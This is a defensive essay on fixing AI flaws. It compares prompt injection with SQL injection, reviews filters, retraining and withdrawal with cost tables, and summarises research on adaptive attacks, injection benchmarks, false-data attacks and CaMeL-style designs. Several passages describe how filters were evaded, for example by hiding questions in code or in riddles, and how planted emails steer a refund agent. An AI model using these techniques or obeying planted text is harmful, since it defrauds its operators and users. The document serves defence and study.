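Robust training still clearly reduced standard accuracy in the most recent comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a related design. The average loss of standard accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the attack. About half of the comparisons relied on a related design. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs where every match was exact, the average loss was 8.5 points. Robust models beat their ordinary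 counterparts in only two cases, both by about 0.4 points.

Robustness has improved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 75.3 per cent under attack and 93.6 per cent on ordinary pictures, while Yang and colleagues' best score under attack in 2020 was 52.3 per cent, and the attack was weaker. Researchers are still trying to reduce the remaining loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares a new training method with nine earlier ones that had this aim, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes its own modest loss as "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

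These percentages can't be used to predict how much performance a language model would lose if it were repaired. Image researchers can define an attack as a small change to each pixel, but a fraudster who writes to the shop can compose a completely new email. The image results are useful mainly because they show that robustness still reduces accuracy even when the attack is unusually well defined and has been studied for more than a decade.

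### Retraining and unlearning

Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training, because at every step the training program searches for the alteration to the input that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights on the altered input. Tsipras and colleagues note that it may also need more data. They found that it could improve accuracy on unaltered inputs when there were few training examples, but as the training set grew, the improvement shrank and then became a loss.

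The developer of a language model would normally fine-tune the existing model on examples of attacks paired with the right response, rather than retrain it from scratch. That is much cheaper, but the developer then has to retest everything else the model does. The refund shop may not have this option if the supplier controls the weights, and the supplier may not consider one customer's fraud losses reason enough to act.

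Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. It suits flaws with an identifiable source, such as a poisoned batch of old emails or a customer's address that the model sometimes repeats. Retraining without the data is certain to work, but it takes a lot of computation. A developer can reduce this by dividing the data into ten slices, for example, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. Removing a record then means retraining only one model, on a tenth of the data. But because each model learns from less data, users will usually get less accurate answers from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a removal.

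Approximate unlearning takes less computation. The developer trains the finished model a little further to make the unwanted material less likely to appear. Success is hard to confirm, because a model that no longer gives the address when asked directly may still give it when asked a different question. Later fine-tuning can also bring the material back. Neither kind of unlearning does much to stop emails from persuading the assistant, because its readiness to be persuaded doesn't come from any particular record and is closely related to its ability to understand an honest customer's complaint.

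### Filters and false alarms

A guardrail filter avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the model's weights. However, it needs extra computing power and blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway.

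Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their filter, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. One apparent success depended on an ordinary software error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had raised an alarm. The early version also refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built an improved version and tested it with automated attacks that had not been used in its training. The system refused over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent without the filters. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing. The 3,000-hour test and the 0.38-point rise involved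 different versions of the filter, so they don't show that one system both resisted the human attackers and added so few refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later found two ways around filters of this type. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in riddles and code words that looked innocent to a classifier that never saw the question. These tricks also made the model less accurate. On a difficult science test, its score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one such attack and to 32 per cent under another.

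The new system built by Cunningham and colleagues reads questions and answers together. A detector that needs very little computing checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier, which helps to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal, a figure that includes any genuine attacks. It needed 3.5 per cent of the extra computing that the previous generation of filters used. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 per cent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but their own filter of the older design refused just 0.073 per cent. The new design therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the fall in refusals, though its saving in computing is much clearer.

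The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic ran all these evaluations on its own products, and the filters cover a subject that few customers mention. Fraudulent refund requests are harder to filter because fraudsters write their emails to look like honest ones.

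Even a very accurate filter can block mostly honest people if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter detects 99 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 good requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Only about one blocked request in 51 is an attack. Raising detection to 100 per cent would stop one more attack, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would avoid blocking about 4,500 legitimate requests. At the original false alarm rate, the filter is worth having only if an average attack does at least 50 times as much damage as wrongly blocking one customer. A request about nerve agents could plausibly do that much damage, but a fraudulent request for a £30 refund is less likely to.

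Spam filters work under easier conditions. If half of one million messages were spam, a filter with the same error rates would block 495,000 spam messages and 2,500 good ones, so over 99 per cent of what it blocked would be spam. Intrusion detection software, which watches a network for signs of attack, is a closer comparison because hostile traffic is usually a tiny share of the total. Security staff have long had to cope with alerts that are mostly false, and they often send an alert to an analyst instead of cutting the connection automatically. The service in the example could do the same, but at three minutes each, its 5,100 flagged requests would take about 255 hours of staff time. Anthropic's detector, which needs little compute, makes a similar arrangement practical by using a larger classifier in place of the analyst. Developers can also defend against planted instructions by designing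 the system to keep instructions separate from data.

### Taking the model out of service

Withdrawing the model is the only option that reliably stops attacks on it, but this also stops all of its useful work. The shop would have to send customers back to the web form and hire clerks for the cases the form cannot handle. Musser and colleagues add that removing one component of a complex system can affect the rest in ways that are hard to predict. The shop might find, for instance, that its buyers had been relying on the assistant's notes to spot faulty products.

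In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a government order rather than its own weighing of risks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that US export controls required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute when one call succeeded and the next returned an error message telling him to use an older model, Opus 4.8. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

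The episode shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw one whose weights it has released. How much a withdrawal disrupts customers depends heavily on whether they have a substitute. Customers who could switch to Opus 4.8 lost some quality, while a product that worked only with Fable 5 would have stopped working.

Fable 5 then returned with additional filters. According to the website Agentpedia, requests that trigger the filters, including some routine programming work, go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says the filters block one reported attack technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well they block techniques that nobody has reported. Passing flagged requests to an older model is still a sensible way to limit the harm from false alarms, because a customer whose request is wrongly flagged gets a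 weaker answer instead of none.

### A repair decision for the refund assistant

The shop can compare these options with the expected-loss calculation it would use for the web form. Suppose, using invented figures, that fraudsters have learned to talk the assistant into paying refunds, and the shop loses £50,000 a month. A filter would reduce the fraud to £10,000 a month but block honest customers whose business is worth £8,000. Retraining would cost £60,000 once, after which the remaining fraud and slightly worse service would together cost £11,000 a month. Withdrawal would end this fraud but cost £30,000 a month in clerks' wages and lost customers.

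| Option | One-off cost | Monthly cost | Total after 6 months | Total after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | £50,000 | £300,000 | £600,000 |
| Filter | – | £18,000 | £108,000 | £216,000 |
| Retrain | £60,000 | £11,000 | £126,000 | £192,000 |
| Withdraw | – | £30,000 | £180,000 | £360,000 |

Retraining costs £60,000 but saves £7,000 a month compared with the filter, so it pays for itself in about nine months. If the shop expects to replace the model sooner, it should choose the filter. Nine months is a long time to keep the same language model in use. The successive filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested guarded three different Claude models. A separate filter may also remain useful with the next model, although it will need new tests. The developer would have to repeat the retraining on the new model to keep its benefit.

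The table's figures hold only if fraudsters carry on as before. If they learn to get around the filter and it stops only 20 per cent of the losses, the remaining fraud costs £40,000 a month and the total cost rises to £48,000. The filter is then barely better than doing nothing, and withdrawal is much cheaper. The filter beats withdrawal only while it stops more than 56 per cent of the losses. The shop should therefore keep measuring that share with evidence independent of the filter, such as a monthly check of refunds against returned goods. Otherwise, if the number of alarms fell, the shop couldn't tell whether the fraudsters had left or had found a way through.

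The same calculation applies to ordinary software flaws, but the case for repair is stronger. Correcting the web form costs £1,500, removes nearly all of the loss and turns away no honest customers, so there is rarely a reason to compare it with a filter or a shutdown. For the assistant, repair has to be compared with the other options, and the best choice can change from month to month.

### Conventional flaws without a clean fix

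Some conventional flaws are also difficult or impossible to remove. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. A malicious program can work out secret data by timing that memory's responses. Software patches for Meltdown separated the operating system's memory more strictly from that of other programs. The patches noticeably slowed programs that often call on the operating system, but hardly affected the speed of some other tasks.

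Spectre is harder to fix, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a class of flaws that experts consider unpatchable in general. Modern processors get much of their speed from running instructions early, so removing the flaw completely would make them much slower. This is the closest conventional parallel to the robustness-accuracy trade-off, because in both cases attackers exploit something that makes the product work well. But a retrained model may give different answers, and the shop may learn which ones only when customers complain, whereas a patched processor gives the same answers more slowly, and a company can measure the slowdown on its own programs in an afternoon.

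Some industrial control systems, such as factory controllers, cannot stop for an update, so their operators isolate the vulnerable machine instead of patching it. A pump controller needs only a few kinds of command, so a firewall can reject everything else. A similar barrier could limit the payments made by an AI assistant that handles refunds, but it could do much less about the messages the assistant reads, because the assistant has to accept free text from strangers.

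Internet routing is unpatchable for a different reason. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol has no way to check these claims. A network can therefore divert other people's traffic by announcing addresses that don't belong to it. As a partial remedy, operators can publish signed records of who may announce which addresses and reject announcements that conflict with them, but the protection depends on other networks doing the same. Sinha and colleagues describe the protocol as too entrenched to replace. In September 2025, they argued that AI systems were not yet tied to insecure designs in this way, which gave developers a chance to agree on safer ones. That argument becomes weaker as more businesses connect AI assistants to their payment systems.

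Sinha and colleagues describe how the industry deals with Spectre and routing flaws: it patches against particular attacks where it can, makes other attacks harder to carry out, and adds several layers of defence. Companies do much the same with AI models. In both conventional IT and AI, then, some flaws can be patched and others can only be mitigated, although the side effects of repairing a model are harder to predict.

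### When finding and repairing flaws is enough

Majumdar and Chavan studied mathematically whether a defender who works in rounds of testing and repair will ever run out of flaws to fix. They set out three conditions. Testing must always have some minimum chance of finding each attack that still works. Every attack the defender finds must receive an effective repair by the next round. Later changes must not undo earlier repairs.

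If all three conditions hold and the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender will eventually stop every attack. If there are N attacks and the defender has at least an ε chance of finding each remaining one in any round, the probability that some attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Repair time depends heavily on how far each repair generalises. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round of testing tries one of them at random. If a repair stops only the attack just tried, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to stop them all, because late rounds almost always repeat an attack that no longer works. If the attacks fall into 20 families of 50 and each repair stops a whole family, the average is 72 rounds. Blocking one wording at a time is therefore a poor strategy, even when each block works perfectly.

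The guarantee weakens when new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, for example because a model can read longer conversations. The defender may then stop each attack eventually, but at any given moment some attack still works, which is all a persistent attacker needs. Majumdar and Chavan cite a separate proof that no fixed set of filters can stop every possible attack. Their own result is consistent with this because their defender keeps updating.

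It is difficult to make lasting repairs to a model, because retraining can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping two growing collections of test cases, one of attacks that the system must block and one of harmless requests that it must allow, and checking every update against both. The harmless requests prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything. Programmers already test ordinary software this way and call it regression testing. But because a language model's answers vary, a single successful test proves little, and the developer has to decide what rate of failure is acceptable.

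Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much a defender should spend. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits itself first and the other responds after seeing that choice. The defender chooses how fast to find flaws before an attack, at a rate m, and how fast to repair them after one, at a rate μ. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that a successful attack keeps working, pays c for each unit of effort, and finds flaws at a rate r per unit of effort. The attacker does best by giving up when

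m × μ ≥ v × r / c

In one illustration, v is 4 and all the other quantities are 1. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 4, so attacking is worthwhile, and the attacker succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both rates, the left side rises to 4 and attacking is no longer worthwhile. Doubling only the speed of repair reduces the chance of a successful attack from 50 to about 29 per cent and halves how long each success lasts. Complete deterrence may still cost more than the losses it would prevent. If so, the defender does better to buy less protection and accept some attacks.

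The formula also shows why a measure can work without repairing the model. If the refund shop limits payments so that a successful attack earns a quarter as much, v falls from 4 to 1 and attacking is no longer worthwhile, even though the model is as easy to persuade as before.

Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real attacks. They also assume that a defender can always buy repairs at a steady price, and they leave the damage repairs do to ordinary service for future work. For an AI model, that damage can be the largest part of the cost. In the shop's case, the filter's cost of £8,000 a month comes entirely from turning away honest customers.

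## Separating instructions from data in language models

A filter on the refund assistant turns away honest customers because it can't reliably identify which emails are attacks. The shop wouldn't need to identify them if a customer's text could never act as an instruction. Programmers achieved this separation of instructions from data for databases decades ago, with almost no loss to honest users, but nobody has managed it inside a language model.

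### How a database keeps the two apart

A trust boundary is a point where material from people the owner doesn't control reaches a component the owner relies on. In the shop's web form, it lies between the box for the order number and the database that holds everyone's orders. The form's program queries the database in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build the query by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

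```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + typed_text + "'"
```

If a customer types 1042, the database returns order 1042. If a fraudster types `1042' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '1042' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after 1042 ends the value early, so the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition, and the fraudster gets the whole table. This is SQL injection. The cure is a parameterised query:

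```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?
```

The program sends the customer's text separately, as a value for the question mark. The query's structure is already fixed, so the database can only compare that value with the order numbers. It finds no order with the number `1042' OR '1'='1` and returns nothing.

A filter that blocked quotation marks would also stop many of these attacks, but it would reject a customer called O'Brien. A parameterised query accepts the name and still stops the attack. Even so, parameterised queries spread slowly. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010, and says they are now rare in websites.

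### The same attack in an email

Suppose a customer emails the shop's assistant to say that a mug arrived broken, and includes a note addressed to the refund system saying that a manager has approved £400. The assistant's software combines the shop's standing instructions, the email and the order record into one prompt and splits it into tokens. The model processes all the tokens with the same weights and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Its output can include a reply to the customer and tool calls, which the software carries out. If the note makes a call to refund £400 the likely continuation, the software issues the refund.

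The shop can put markers around the email to label it as data. The model's training makes it tend to treat marked text as data, but other text in the prompt can outweigh that tendency. By contrast, a database enforces the boundary between instructions and data in code, which works the same way whatever the customer types.

A database only has to compare the customer's text with its records, but the assistant has to interpret the email and let it affect what happens next. The email is untrusted, yet the shop wants the assistant to act on a request in it such as "Please refund the card I paid with." No punctuation separates that request from the false note about the manager.

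David C, a technical director at NCSC-UK, therefore prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy, a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. For example, a print server may be able to open every file on an office network. An employee who cannot open the payroll file can get a copy by asking the server to print it. The server can prevent this by checking the employee's permissions instead of its own, because every print job carries the sender's name. In the assistant's prompt, however, the shop's sentences and the fraudster's arrive in one stream, and the model has no dependable record of who wrote what, which makes the system what David C calls "inherently confusable".

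He passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This applies the print server's fix to the whole model. A customer can't issue refunds, so a model that has read a customer's email couldn't issue them either. That would be secure, but it would stop the assistant from issuing the refunds the shop bought it to handle.

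### Can the risk be removed?

David C's argument has four steps:

1. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far.
2. Nothing inside the model therefore enforces a boundary between instructions and data.
3. Markers, training and detectors add a distinction that the technology lacks, so they work only partly.
4. Owners can therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but cannot remove the risk.

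The claim about next tokens is accurate, but it doesn't prove much by itself. Ordinary computer memory also stores instructions and data as the same kind of bits. Attackers exploited this by sending oversized inputs that spilled into other parts of memory, where the processor ran them as instructions. Engineers responded with hardware that marks areas of memory as data and stops the processor from running them. Instructions and data can therefore be kept separate in a technology that doesn't distinguish them, if something outside it enforces the separation.

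The claim that current models enforce no boundary has better support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, told a 2026 conference that models process system prompts, user requests and retrieved documents as a single sequence, with no reliable way to enforce different privileges for each. A model can still separate instructions from data to some degree. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for models that answer a single message, and offers a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone.

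Partial defences can be useful, and David C recommends several, including markers around outside text. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* overstates his view when it describes such measures as "doomed to failure". He writes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

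### Published defences against attackers who adapt

The best evidence that these defences are partial comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs proposed candidate texts, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

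The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, which *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes as a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, and the adaptive attacks more than 95 per cent. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the adaptive attacks 96 per cent. Three of four separate detectors failed against more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth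 failed against 71 per cent.

These figures show that a determined attacker can succeed, but they don't measure how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computing power and gave the attacking program the detectors' confidence scores, which a fraudster emailing the shop wouldn't see. They also tested different defences on different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. But keeping a defence secret may not help much. The human participants had only limited information, yet they collectively succeeded on every test in a selected set, compared with 69 per cent for the automated search. However, a test counted as a success if just one of the hundreds of participants succeeded. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be most of the attackers the shop faces.

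### How far training has lowered success rates

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early work on adversarial examples, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection. Adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacks, worked better. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker in a similar way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

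External tests also show improvement. The security company Gray Swan, working with British and American government institutes and several developers, built a benchmark from attacks that people found in a public competition. The attacks are meant to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or make payments. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

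| Model | Published by | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable. OpenAI's set of attacks was larger and included later ones. Anthropic also ran its own models without extra safeguards, whereas OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Both sets were fixed lists, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

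In July 2026 Anthropic also published results for Opus 5 against adaptive attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts at each scenario. The results below are for models that reason at length before acting.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken at least once | Opus 5 with safeguards, scenarios broken |
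|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (operating a screen) | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

These are large improvements within one model family. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the last figure as evidence that the problem may be solved, at least for browser agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) is more cautious. It says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

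In the coding test of Opus 5, fewer than one attempt in 150 succeeded, but repeated attempts still broke about a third of the scenarios. Robustness in one setting is also a poor guide to robustness in another. Against Anthropic's Mythos 5, 0.45 per cent of attempts succeeded in the coding test, compared with 29.7 per cent in the browser test without safeguards. Anthropic had trained the coding attacker on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. On the other hand, the attackers in these tests could practise on the exact scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot do. Anthropic had not yet begun its public bug bounty for Opus 5.

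Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the tests change. Anthropic earlier reported that 8.0 per cent of browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, or 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. The rate for the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5 per cent in the current browser test, probably because the test became harder. Comparing companies can be impossible because some publish few or no results. In a comparison published before Astra's release, VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, and only one score on known attacks for GPT-5.5.

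More training doesn't guarantee further progress either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times. This fits the earlier calculation about repairs, in which stopping a whole family of attacks mattered far more than stopping a single wording of an attack.

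### False data instead of false instructions

A model that has learned to ignore planted instructions can still be misled by planted false information. Instead of telling the assistant to pay £400, a fraudster might make part of the email look like the shop's own record that the goods were returned. The assistant would then follow the shop's instructions, but rely on false evidence.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted instructions and false data against an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo. Without added defences, 0.2 per cent of 935 planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1 per cent of 108 attacks using false data. An input filter detected none of the 108 and made no useful difference. The planted instructions came from a fixed list of known attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often, but the gap is still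 large. Training had taught the model to distrust commands in outside text, which helps little against false data that contains no commands.

Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text makes it harder to forge a record. In a separate test on structured records, this cut the attack success rate from 31–43 per cent, depending on the model, to 3 per cent or less. But accuracy on legitimate tasks fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent, because web addresses and file names contain the same punctuation. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which solves the same problem for names such as O'Brien in conventional databases.

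Conventional systems also accept false data. A parameterised query will store a false claim about a broken mug just as it would a true one. But the web form's program keeps information from the customer and information from the warehouse in separate fields, so their sources stay distinct, while the assistant's model may confuse the two.

### The comparison with phishing

Like language models, staff follow instructions in emails from strangers. No patch stops people from falling for phishing, but organisations employ them despite the risk. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that defending agents is much more like defending an organisation's people than securing traditional software. *Beware the poisoned prompt*, by Collard, who works for a company that sells security training, similarly describes prompt injection as phishing for AI.

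The comparison is a sound guide to management. An organisation that expects some phishing to succeed limits what any one employee can do, watches for unusual activity and plans its response. The same measures reduce the harm from a deceived assistant, and David C recommends similar ones. The comparison also shows that attackers' ability to deceive language models is not reason alone to ban them.

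Shop clerks and AI assistants can both be deceived, but the risks aren't necessarily equally large. Twenty clerks have different habits, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the others. Twenty copies of an assistant share the same weights, so an email that deceives one will often deceive the rest. The same attack can even work on other companies' models, since Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks partly because they worked on several models. A fraudster can also pay for access to the same model and practise in private, but can't practise on a clerk without the clerk noticing.

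Models have some advantages over people. A model doesn't get tired, and its developer can improve every copy at once, which staff training can't do. But controls designed for people don't always work for models. Fogel described attacks in which lists of pre-approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attack needed.

### Enforcing separation outside the model

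Hardware outside the program can keep instructions separate from data in computer memory, and developers can similarly build a boundary around a language model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

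| Design | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Requests that the designers did not foresee | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before it reads outside data. | Changing course because of what it reads | Alter the details, such as the text of an email |
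| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Anything that doesn't fit the restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools. | Planning that depends on the content | Put false content into the second model's output |
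| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives. | Tasks whose steps nobody can predict | Alter the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply. | Replies that depend on the original wording | Influence the first action, before the deletion |

How much usefulness a design gives up depends on the task. For an assistant that manages its owner's email, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the choice of actions to depend only rarely on what incoming messages say, so planning in advance would sacrifice little. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the first results to decide whether to run another query. For a customer service chatbot, they suggest a list of approved requests, which would block any reasonable request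 that nobody had thought of.

Most of these designs protect a trusted user from a third party's text. Planning in advance, for example, gives no protection if the attacker writes the request that the model plans from. The refund assistant's customers are both its users and its possible attackers, so the shop would have to supply the plan.

### CaMeL step by step

The best-known attempt to build such a boundary is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It extends the dual LLM design by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose the shop's manager asks an assistant to send a list of damaged goods to the supplier named in a delivery note. The manager is trusted, but the note came from outside.

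1. A privileged model reads the manager's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the note. It writes a short program: fetch the note, find the supplier's address in it, fetch the list of damaged goods, and email the list to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs someone to understand the note, the interpreter passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns only the address.
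4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records its origin. Anything the program derives from the address inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies. One policy might forbid sending customer data to an address taken from an outside document.

A planted instruction in the note can change the address, but it can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the dual LLM design protects the plan by itself, and that CaMeL adds the labels and policies to handle corrupted values. The interpreter enforces the policies whatever the two models write, so this part of the defence resembles a parameterised query.

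The protection depends on the quality of the policies and the tracking. In the GPT-5.2 tests, only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack that used false data. Every other defence tested, including CaMeL with ordinary tracking, let through at least 22.2 per cent of these attacks. Indirect influence occurs when outside text determines whether a step happens but supplies none of the values in it. For example, a program might pay £30 to the card on file if the customer's email says that a mug was broken. The amount and the card come from the shop's records, but whether the program pays depends on the email.

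CaMeL also restricts what an agent can do. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the privileged model must be given the format of each tool's output in advance, so somebody has to document every tool, although this is a modest, one-time job. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the privileged model can use only a limited form of Python. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the method to agents that operate a screen, and the plans had to be long enough to cover whatever might appear on it.

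Separating instructions from data can add considerable processing. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) tested another model on 200 AgentDojo cases and found that the average time per case rose from 6.31 to 81.7 seconds. For browser agents on newer models, *SPIDES* (2026) estimated that a related design raised the cost per task from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

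Better engineering may remove much of the extra token use that defences require, but it has not yet stopped them from reducing the number of tasks agents complete. *CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on agents that use small language models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and agents using it completed about 29 per cent of their tasks while under attack. CapLite, the paper's new design, stopped all the attacks, and agents using it completed about as many tasks. They used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 with CaMeL and 28,000 with no defence. Agents using three looser defences completed between 34.9 and 40.6 per cent of tasks, but these defences let through between 214 and 676 attacks, and the one with the highest completion rate also let through the most attacks. Larger models would probably complete more tasks under any of these defences, so the differences between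 defences matter more than the absolute completion rates.

Companies have been slow to adopt such designs. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM design in 2026, and that pilot projects fail when security limits prevent the agent from doing enough to be useful. Parameterised queries also took years to spread, even though programmers gave up almost nothing by using them.

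Designs with stronger guarantees stop the model from acting freely on what it reads, but owners often buy the model to do exactly that. In the refund assistant, every payment depends on what a customer wrote, so a strict policy against payments influenced by outside text would block every refund. The shop could instead let a quarantined model extract an order number and choose one of five reasons for the refund, and leave ordinary code to check the order and pay. An attacker who planted an instruction could then only submit a false claim, which a fraudster could already do through the web form. But the five reasons would not cover some claims, such as that of the customer with the ruined birthday.

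## How much access and autonomy to give an AI system

To handle a claim like the one about the ruined birthday, the assistant's model has to make a decision about money after reading a stranger's email, and an attacker will sometimes influence that decision. The damage then depends on how much access the shop has given the assistant and how long the assistant can act before anyone checks its actions.

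### Least privilege for programs and agents

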